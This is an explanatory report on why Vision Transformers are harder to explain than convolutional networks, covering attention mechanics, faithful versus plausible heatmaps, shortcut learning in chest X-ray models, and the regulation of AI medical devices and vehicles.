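# Explaining Vision Transformers in high-stakes use: why it matters and why it is harder than for convolutional networks

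## How convolutional networks and Vision Transformers read an image

A Vision Transformer is a neural network that analyses an image by cutting it into square patches and letting every patch exchange information with every other. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2020. Before that, nearly all image models were convolutional networks, which use small filters to detect local patterns and combine them into larger ones layer by layer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes these two as the dominant designs in computer vision.

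Vision Transformers are entering medical imaging and automated driving, where people want to know why a model answered as it did. *Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Kashefi, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts a tumour from a medical image. The user may want to know which parts of the image led to the prediction, but the model outputs only a score for each possible answer. Researchers disagree about how much more the existing explanation methods reveal, and much of the disagreement is about what happens between the pixels and the score.

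### Filters and feature maps

A colour picture is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, typically 3 × 3 pixels across, which makes 27 weights when it works on a colour picture directly. The network lays the filter over one spot, multiplies every number there by the matching weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum, with the same weights, until it has covered the picture. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the result as

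f(i, j, k) = max(wₖᵀx(i, j), 0)

where x(i, j) is the piece of input centred on position (i, j) and wₖ holds the weights of filter number k. The outputs of one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map. If the weights respond to vertical edges, the feature map is a chart of where the vertical edges are.

The next layer runs its own filters over these maps, so each filter covers a larger region of the original picture and can respond to combinations of features, such as a corner where two edges meet. In every layer, the top left of a feature map still corresponds to the top left of the picture.

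*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a family of convolutional networks. ResNet takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and sorts it into one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The first layer produces maps of 112 × 112 positions, and later stages shrink them to 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7. The number of maps grows as they shrink, reaching 2,048 in the last stage of the 50-layer version.

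Two simple steps turn those maps into an answer. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and a linear layer computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of the means. Lin and colleagues had proposed this pooling partly because it is easier to interpret than the stack of fully connected layers that earlier networks had at the end. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, made the reason explicit by swapping the order of the two sums:

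score of class c = Σₖ wₖᶜ Σₓᵧ fₖ(x, y) = Σₓᵧ Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)

The right-hand side sums over places, so a ResNet's score splits, up to a constant, into 49 contributions, one for each cell of the 7 × 7 grid. Zhou and colleagues drew such contributions over the picture as an early kind of heatmap. The split is exact only for the last layer. By then each cell has gathered information from a wide area of the picture, so its contribution may also depend on parts of the picture outside that cell.

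### One picture through ViT-B/16

The transformer came from machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced it to process a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The paper's ViT-B/16 model is the "Base" size with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and has 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

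The model divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token that also happens to have 768 entries. Because attention alone does not account for order, the model adds to each patch's token a learned position embedding, a vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. It also puts a class token at the front, which starts out the same for every image and contains no pixel data, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

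Every layer then does two things. The first is attention. The model multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and compares every query with every key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all 197 tokens, one per row, and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ is a 197 × 197 table of scores. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total for its row, which gives positive shares that sum to 1, called attention weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying by V gives each token a blend of all the value vectors in those proportions. The division by √d is meant to help training, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products of long vectors grow large enough to push softmax into a range where its gradients nearly vanish.

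Each layer of ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel heads, each with its own matrices and with queries of length 64. In the usual description, the model joins the heads' outputs end to end and projects them back to 768 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is algebraically the same as each head working alone and adding its own result. The paper describes a head as moving information from one token to another. The head's queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

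The second step is a feed-forward block, a two-layer network that expands each token to 3,072 entries, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. It processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention.

Neither step overwrites a token. In symbols, with LN for a rescaling of the vector, MSA for the 12 heads together and MLP for the feed-forward block, one layer computes

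z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z, and then z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

The added z and z′ are shortcut connections like those He and colleagues used in ResNet. They had found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), and that adding shortcuts reduced the deeper network's error to 25.0%. In a transformer, these connections make each token's vector a running total of its original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues named this total the residual stream. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) writes it out for a Vision Transformer. Rescaling aside, the class token's final vector is the sum of its starting value, one term for each feed-forward block, and one attention term for every combination of layer, head and source token. Each attention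 term is an attention weight times a transformed copy of the source token's vector.

After the twelfth layer, a linear layer computes the class scores from the class token, without using the other 196 vectors. A patch can therefore affect the scores only if attention carries its information to the class token, directly or through other patches.

A single answer involves 12 layers × 12 heads × 197², or about 5.6 million, attention weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues usually fine-tuned their models on larger pictures of 384 × 384 pixels, which raises the count to about 48 million. Of the 5.6 million, only 28,224 run from the class token to a patch, and these are the weights usually drawn as an attention map. No single weight explains the answer. A weight of 0.3 gives the size of a patch's share, but whether that share pushed the answer towards "malignant" or away from it depends on what the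 value vector contained and how later layers processed it.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that little of the Vision Transformer's design is specific to images. A convolutional network has neighbourhood and position built into every layer. A Vision Transformer uses the image's two-dimensional structure only when the image is cut into patches and when the position embeddings are adjusted for images of a new size, and it has to learn the rest in training. Their trained models did learn much of this structure. Nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and rows and columns were recognisable in the embeddings. In the lowest layers, some heads spread their attention over most of the image, which no 3 × 3 filter can do, while others stayed local.

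Because Vision Transformers have so few built-in assumptions, they need more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained them on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, they scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, they outperformed ResNets, and the largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. They also needed roughly two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same performance, which largely explains why people adopted them.

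### Variants

The cost of attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, and two well-known variants exist mainly to avoid that.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) computes attention only inside windows of 7 × 7 patches. It shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. The first patches are 4 × 4 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 3,136 tokens. In the first stage, the windows cut the number of attention weights by a factor of 64.

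Linear attention removes the table of weights. *EfficientViT* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the exponential inside softmax with ReLU(Q)ReLU(K)ᵀ, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The model can then combine keys and values first and reuse the result for every query, so it never computes a weight for each pair of tokens. The resulting attention is more diffuse, and *EfficientViT* adds convolutions to recover local detail. *HSMLA* (2026) builds on the same approach.

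The DINO models differ in being self-supervised, meaning that they learn from images without labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a Vision Transformer with 7 billion parameters this way and distilled it into smaller Vision Transformers and convolutional networks, which others can use as a pretrained first stage for their own tasks.

Vision-language models use a Vision Transformer to encode images. The best known is CLIP, which is trained to bring the vector of an image and the vector of its caption closer together. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class and picks the closest. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examines a version with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 256 patch tokens, which has the same basic design as ViT-B/16 but is considerably larger.

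### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A post-hoc explanation is computed after the fact, for a model that was not designed to provide one. For images, it is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which scores each region by its supposed importance to the prediction. Because a heatmap only scores locations, it cannot show how properties without a location, such as an object's size or shape, affected the output, as Gandelsman and colleagues note.

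A heatmap can be wrong even about which parts of an image mattered to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. It distinguishes the claim's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. The paper is about language models, but the same distinction applies to images.

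Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and a heatmap colours the cloudy area in the left lung. A radiologist would have pointed to the same spot, so the map is highly plausible. But suppose the heatmap method simply colours any region with strong contrast, while the model responded to a marker that one hospital stamps in the corner of its films. The map would look just as good if all the model's weights were replaced with random numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates the lesson of earlier experiments that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same when the weights are randomized.

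Conversely, a map can be faithful but look broken. The Waterbirds test set places photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, often the wrong one. The background is a confounder, something that tends to accompany the right answer without being part of it. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the heads in CLIP that they associated with the background, accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures rose from 48% to 73%, which is good evidence that the background had been causing many of the errors. If CLIP misclassified a duck because of the forest behind it, a faithful heatmap would highlight the trees instead of the duck, and most people would wrongly blame the map rather than the model.

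This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing a heatmap with regions that experts have marked doesn't solve the problem, because similarity to human highlights is a common measure of plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes.

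Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it reached its answers.

The same applies to attention. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and its weights can at least be inspected and are part of the model's computation. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that methods called "inherently interpretable" need the same tests as post-hoc methods.

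They don't expect any method to pass perfectly. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so a critic who looks for an input where it goes wrong will find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. On that view, a heatmap method could be good enough for one Vision Transformer but useless for another, or reliable on clear-cut scans but not on borderline ones.

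## Why an unexplained image model is a problem in medicine and transport

How faithful an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Before release, developers want to know whether a model relies on something irrelevant. Doctors and drivers want to notice when a particular answer is wrong. After an accident, investigators and courts want to know what failed and who is responsible. Some laws also require companies to provide information or explanations.

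Arguments for explanation often fail to separate its different purposes. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, argue that opacity stops doctors from checking a prediction against medical knowledge and from justifying or contesting advice they do not understand, and that it may weaken informed consent. These are fair concerns, but an explanation that helps with one may be useless for another.

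The concerns already apply in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 331 of them that year. Its radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of the total, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

In a well-documented example of a hidden shortcut, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, then tested it on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reports the network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.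 The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals it had trained on, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

Much of the difference came from how common pneumonia was at each hospital. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against about 1% at NIH, so a model that can identify the hospital can do well without using any information from the lungs. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray had an AUC of 0.861. Such a rule doesn't help within a single hospital, where the network's AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

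The hospitals were also very easy to tell apart. A network that Zech and colleagues trained only for that purpose recognised more than 99.9% of the pictures from both. To see whether a pneumonia model would exploit this, they put together five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
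| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital revealed about the disease, the better the model looked at home and the worse it did elsewhere. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are imprecise.)

These findings did not depend on heatmaps. Zech and colleagues drew heatmaps only for the network that recognised hospitals, not for the pneumonia model. Those heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image and a metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. However, the token was not the only cue, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in the network's final grid were each enough to identify an NIH picture with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspected subtle differences in how hospitals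 take, process or compress their images. If a pneumonia model used a cue like that, its heatmap could show colour almost everywhere, including over the lungs, which might well reassure a developer.

The researchers found another cue only by looking through the images by hand. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of portable scanner from the wards, and its X-rays had inverted colours, with air appearing white. A network could perfectly separate the two departments' portable scans, which also had different pneumonia rates (33% in the emergency department and 41% on the wards).

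In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem in this case. That is plausible if the model relied on a token in the corner of the image, but doubtful if it relied on a cue spread over most of the image.

Heatmaps were more useful with Covid-19, because anyone can see when they highlight the wrong place. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes how DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps and image-generating networks to show that models classified most X-rays by regions outside the lungs.

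Differences between scanners still reduce model performance. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which the AUC of models trained on one manufacturer's scans or one protocol fell by an average of 0.05 when they were tested on others.

A developer looking for shortcuts needs to know how a model behaves across thousands of images, so a heatmap of a single case is of little help. An explanation may be slow and technical for this purpose. It may also raise false alarms, since the developer can test each suspicion by, for example, covering the token and running the model again, but missing a cue that the model uses is a serious failure.

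### Catching one wrong answer

A radiologist reading a patient's scan has no time to experiment with the model and cares only about that scan. To be useful to the radiologist, an explanation must look different when the model is wrong than when it is right.

Heatmaps can fail to explain a model's answer. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Heatmaps tend to highlight edges whatever the class, so someone who sees only the map for the model's chosen answer may find it convincing even if the answer is absurd. A heatmap that highlights the right region still doesn't show how the model used that region.

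A faithful explanation may not help either. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports on a 2020 talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, who works on machine learning for health. Ghassemi cited an experiment, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its weighting formula than when they could not. The formula was the model itself, so the explanation was completely faithful. In Ghassemi's own research, some doctors reached the right diagnosis only when the advice they received was correct, and experts who rated AI advice as less reliable followed it just as much. Ghassemi would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

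A driver who has to take over within seconds has no time to study a heatmap, so explanations of driving models are probably more useful to developers and investigators than to drivers.

### After a failure

An investigator can take weeks to establish what the model received, what it produced and what would have changed the result. Much of this is record-keeping. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as the degree to which every decision can be traced to a specific version of the model. With that version and the original image, an investigator can rerun the model, remove the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes, even if nobody produced an explanation at the time.

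*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* also accepts less than a full account of a system's decision-making, which it considers "neither feasible nor necessary". One acceptable explanation, for example, would be a list of the main factors or of those that decided the result.

Responsibility is harder to settle because it depends on what people could have known. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* says physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, and notes that the prospect of liability already affects how they behave. An unfaithful explanation could do damage here. If a heatmap highlighted the lung while the model responded to a hospital's token, the doctor would have good reason to agree with the model, and the manufacturer could point to that agreement.

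Sometimes a model's errors can't be explained because the model is secret. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as good when several other models showed it was dangerous. Rudin writes that we will never find out why, because the model is proprietary. Better explanation methods don't help an investigator who has no access to the model.

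### Interpretable models or tested ones

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, whose form is constrained so that people can follow what they compute, rather than on explanations of black boxes. Rudin reasons, as do Jacovi and Goldberg, that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Rudin concludes that if the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and the user cannot tell which, the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

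The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. An explanation can leave out most of a model and still correctly show whether the model used the token in the corner, which may be all a developer wants to know. Users may also have other reasons to trust a model, such as a long record of correct answers.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. The evidence is strongest for tabular data. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, is based on more than 130 factors, yet it was no more accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, than three rules about age, sex and previous offences. Rudin suggests a general reason, which is that limited data usually allow many different models of about the same accuracy, and a large enough set of them is likely to include one that people can understand.

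The case is less settled for images. Rudin reports that networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures were roughly as accurate as the black boxes they came from. Borra and colleagues still see a trade-off, because simple models often lack the capacity needed for medical images. Rudin's main policy proposal allows for such a trade-off, since it would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

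Some medical ethicists reject the idea that explanation should take priority. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because of a persuasive theory about how breast cancer recurs, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. These ethicists argue that thorough testing protects patients better than a good explanation does, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it means missing diseases. On this view, regulators should approve a model much as they approve a drug, for specific uses in which it has been shown to work.

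The pneumonia study partly supports this position, since testing at an outside hospital exposed the model's weakness. But Zech and colleagues also describe shortcuts that outside testing could miss. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest tube when the X-ray is taken. A model that detects tubes could do well at every hospital with the same practice, yet miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients. A trial would catch this only if its designers thought to count untreated patients separately, and finding out what the model responds to is one way to get that idea.

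A similar dispute concerns models that predict who will die of pneumonia. One neural network rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and most survived. Defenders of testing reply that the prediction was correct, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. They are right, but somebody has to notice the pattern before ruling out that use.

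In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend validating models thoroughly, both inside and outside the hospital where they were developed, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. In the 2020 talk, though, Ghassemi supported using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias.

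Rudin and Ghassemi agree more than their titles suggest, since both distrust post-hoc explanations as a guide for the person making the decision. They disagree about the remedy, which matters most when the interpretable model is less accurate or nobody has managed to build one. The experiment with the weighting formula also counts against Rudin's remedy as a way to catch single errors, because the model that made people less watchful was interpretable. It does not weaken the case for giving developers a model they can inspect.

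### The evidence behind qXR-Detect

The US FDA's clearance of qXR-Detect on 16 January 2026 shows what a regulator accepts in practice. The software, from the Indian company Qure.ai, marks suspicious regions on adult chest X-rays and sorts them into six categories, such as lung, pleura and bone.

The clearance document, FDA (2026), describes a study in which 18 radiologists, emergency doctors and family doctors read 301 cases with and without the software, at least 28 days apart. The main score goes up when readers mark real abnormalities in the right place and down when they make false marks. It rose from 0.689 without the software to 0.751 with it, a gain of 0.061 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.090). False marks fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image, and 17 of the 18 readers improved. The gain was 0.10 for bone but only 0.01 for hardware such as implants and tubes.

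All of this evidence concerns performance, and the document reports no test of what in an image the model relies on. The marked regions are the device's output, not an explanation of it, and a separate test compared them with outlines that three annotators had drawn. A mark on a nodule shows the doctor where to look, which helps in catching errors, but it cannot show whether the model would have made the same mark without some cue elsewhere in the image. The data offer some protection against shortcuts tied to one hospital, because the training images came from the US, the EU, India, Vietnam and Brazil, and most of the images in the separate test came from 40 US states. The model could still have learned a shortcut common to all these places.

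The cleared device encodes the image with a convolutional network. The FDA document describes replacing this network with a Vision Transformer only as a possible future change. Qure.ai will explore the change if a better encoder becomes available, hoping the model will make more use of context from the whole image. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a trade analysis, instead states that Qure.ai has already made the replacement.

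The FDA approved the plan for that change along with the device, so Qure.ai can make the switch without a new submission if it follows the plan. The new model would have to improve on the old one without getting worse in any of the six categories, and the tests cover AUC, sensitivity, specificity and results for subgroups. According to the plan, a new architecture may bring "new failure modes", which Qure.ai would address mainly by comparing performance on the same data. As the summary describes it, the plan does not require Qure.ai to check whether the transformer relies on different cues from the network it replaces.

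### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, the FDA's transparency principles and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping do not require a faithful account of a model's internal reasoning.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much and override it. A company could satisfy much of this with good documentation and training, and neither article requires it to prove that a heatmap reflects what the model computed.

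Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A system on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cars are largely outside both articles because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which are to take the Act's requirements into account.

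Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage of patients but not ordinary diagnosis, so a patient whose doctor used a tool like qXR-Detect would normally have no claim under Article 86. The postponement that Legal 500 describes concerns other parts of the Act, and Article 86 still seems to apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems start only in December 2027, and it is unclear how much the right can achieve before then.

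The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people rights over automated decisions. Rudin noted in 2018 that it was unclear whether explanations under the law had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice reduced that uncertainty in February 2025, ruling in a credit-scoring case that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This seems close to requiring faithful explanations. However, the ruling concerns automated decisions, so it probably doesn't apply when a doctor reads the scan and makes the diagnosis.

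In 2024, the US FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The principles are not binding, and the phrase "when available" allows for devices whose logic nobody can describe.

UN Regulation No. 157 requires vehicles with automated lane keeping to carry a recorder. It logs when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving during a crash, and liability often depends on this. But they do not show why the system might have failed to recognise a pedestrian.

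## What in the transformer's design makes its decisions harder to trace

If Qure.ai moves qXR-Detect to a Vision Transformer, the new model may catch more abnormalities, but an analyst will know less in advance about which parts of an image affect its internal values. A convolutional network's architecture guarantees that a value in an early layer depends only on nearby pixels, while a Vision Transformer offers fewer guarantees of this kind. However, comparisons of the two families suggest that some common complaints about transformers also apply to convolutional networks.

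### How far information travels

In a stack of 3 × 3 convolutions, a unit in the first layer depends on a region 3 pixels wide, a unit in the second layer on 5 pixels and a unit in the third on 7. This region is the unit's receptive field, and pixels outside it cannot affect the unit, whatever the weights are. After n layers the receptive field is 2n + 1 pixels wide, so a network that never shrank its feature maps would need 112 layers to span an image 224 pixels wide.

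Attention has no such limit, since any patch can receive information from any other in the first layer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far across the image trained models attend. Most of their models were trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. For each attention head, they averaged the distance between a patch and the patches it drew on, weighted by the attention weights, over 5,000 images. The lowest layers had the mix of local and global heads that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had described, while in the highest layers every head was global.

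Using information from distant parts of the image also changes what the model computes. Raghu and colleagues found that, in the first layer, the most local attention heads produced the output most similar to that of a ResNet's early layers. The similarity fell steadily as the heads' reach increased.

Self-attention makes a Vision Transformer's early layers harder to interpret because it can combine information from anywhere in the image. If an early unit in a ResNet responds strongly at one spot on an X-ray, the cause lies within a few pixels of that spot, but in a Vision Transformer the cause could be a marker in the opposite corner.

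The contrast fades with depth as convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. By the last stage of ResNet-50, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels across, wider than the input image, although pixels near its centre matter most. Raghu and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel affects the middle of a feature map. They found that the influential region grew gradually in ResNets but became much more global about halfway through Vision Transformers. Swin Transformer falls in between, since its windows mean a first-layer token can draw on only a 28 × 28 pixel area.

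Training also affects how far across an image a Vision Transformer's heads attend. When Raghu and colleagues trained their two largest models on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, though those of a smaller model did. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had earlier found that strongly local attention was less pronounced in hybrids that put a ResNet before the transformer, which suggests that local heads serve a similar function to early convolutions.

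Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, kept the architecture fixed and changed only the training recipe. They measured attention distance on a scale where 0 means a patch attends to itself and 1 is the distance between opposite corners of the image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the most local head's attention distance fell from 0.316 under a basic recipe to 0.008 under a modern one. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, was responsible for the drop. The most local head was at 0.024 or below in every version trained with CutMix and above 0.21 in every version trained without it.

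Neighbouring patches are about 0.1 apart on this scale, so a head at 0.008 keeps more than 90% of its attention on the patch itself. Such a head hardly mixes information between patches, so it would be a stretch to say that CutMix turned these heads into convolutions. The experiment used a tiny model, with 2.4 million parameters, but it shows that two Vision Transformers with the same design can route information very differently.

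### Information that leaves its patch

After a few layers of attention, the token for the square in row 3, column 5 also contains information from other parts of the picture. A heatmap that scores tokens and colours the matching squares doesn't account for this. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method for convolutional networks, also relies on features staying in place.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. About 2% of its patch tokens were outliers, with far larger vectors than the rest. They mostly appeared in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. A simple linear model could recover an ordinary token's position 41.7% of the time but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time, and outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. Yet they were much better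 for recognising the image as a whole. In a test of identifying aircraft types, a classifier that used one random outlier was right 79.1% of the time, against 17.1% for one ordinary token, so the token for a patch of empty sky could hold the information that identifies the plane.

Darcet and colleagues interpret the outliers as uninformative patches that the model reuses for storage. They added a few spare tokens, called registers, and the outliers disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieved a similar effect without retraining. In the same paper, moving outliers onto misleading text in pictures made the model 43% more robust to such text, which is good evidence that an outlier suppresses the content of its own patch.

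The pattern does not hold in every model. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed it for the largest DINOv2 model and found outliers in several smaller models, but not in the original DINO. In a small Swin model, the outliers were slightly more useful than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels, so conclusions about one architecture may not hold for another.

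Removing the outliers doesn't return the information to its original location either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch whose final vector was most similar to the class token lay inside a box around the object. It did in 42.7% of pictures for a Vision Transformer and 41.5% for one with registers. The figure was 68.4% for a ResNet, with the average of its features used in place of the class token.

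They then blacked out patches in the input, starting with those most similar to the class token. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 did not fall, even with more than half of the patches blacked out. When they started with the least similar patches instead, accuracy dropped sharply. So a map of similarity to the class token would have highlighted mostly areas that the model did not need.

Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into background tokens because training on whole-image labels does not require the model to keep it in place, and global attention makes spreading easy. Their test partly supported this: restricting every layer of a smaller Vision Transformer to local windows raised the share of hits from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Global attention therefore seems to account for some of the gap with ResNet and some of the model's accuracy.

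Raghu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They compared final-layer tokens with patches of the input and found that tokens away from the image's edge were most similar to their own patch, while ResNet features were similar to patches over a broad area. They attribute this to the shortcut connections, which carry each patch's original embedding forward. But a token can stay similar to its own patch and still contain a lot of information from other patches. For a heatmap, it matters more whether the tokens that resemble the answer lie on the evidence for it, which is closer to what Shi and colleagues tested.

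In many models, the last layer is also a poor guide to location. According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), patches preserve spatial information until the final layer, which spreads the same information to all of them. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports that in ViT-B/16, information about object boundaries peaks in layers 5 and 6, information about depth peaks in layer 8, and both collapse in layer 12. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) found that a patch's position is easy to recover from deep layers in models trained to fill in missing patches, but is easily lost in models trained on labels. A map from the middle layers is therefore often a better guide to location, although it is further from the model's output.

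### The class token

A standard Vision Transformer's score can't be split into contributions from image locations the way a ResNet's can, because it is computed from the class token, which has no location in the image. To find out what a patch contributed, an analyst has to trace its information through the attention layers. Much of that information moves late in the network. Raghu and colleagues found that the class token changes little in the first half of the network and a lot in the second, while the patch tokens do the opposite.

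Dropping the class token and averaging the patch tokens, as Swin does, makes the score split exactly over patches, like a ResNet's. But this split is of little use if every token contains a summary of the whole image. Raghu and colleagues trained a model this way, and it performed about as well as one with a class token. However, its patch tokens were much less tied to their locations, and a classifier could do about as well with a single final token as with all of them together.

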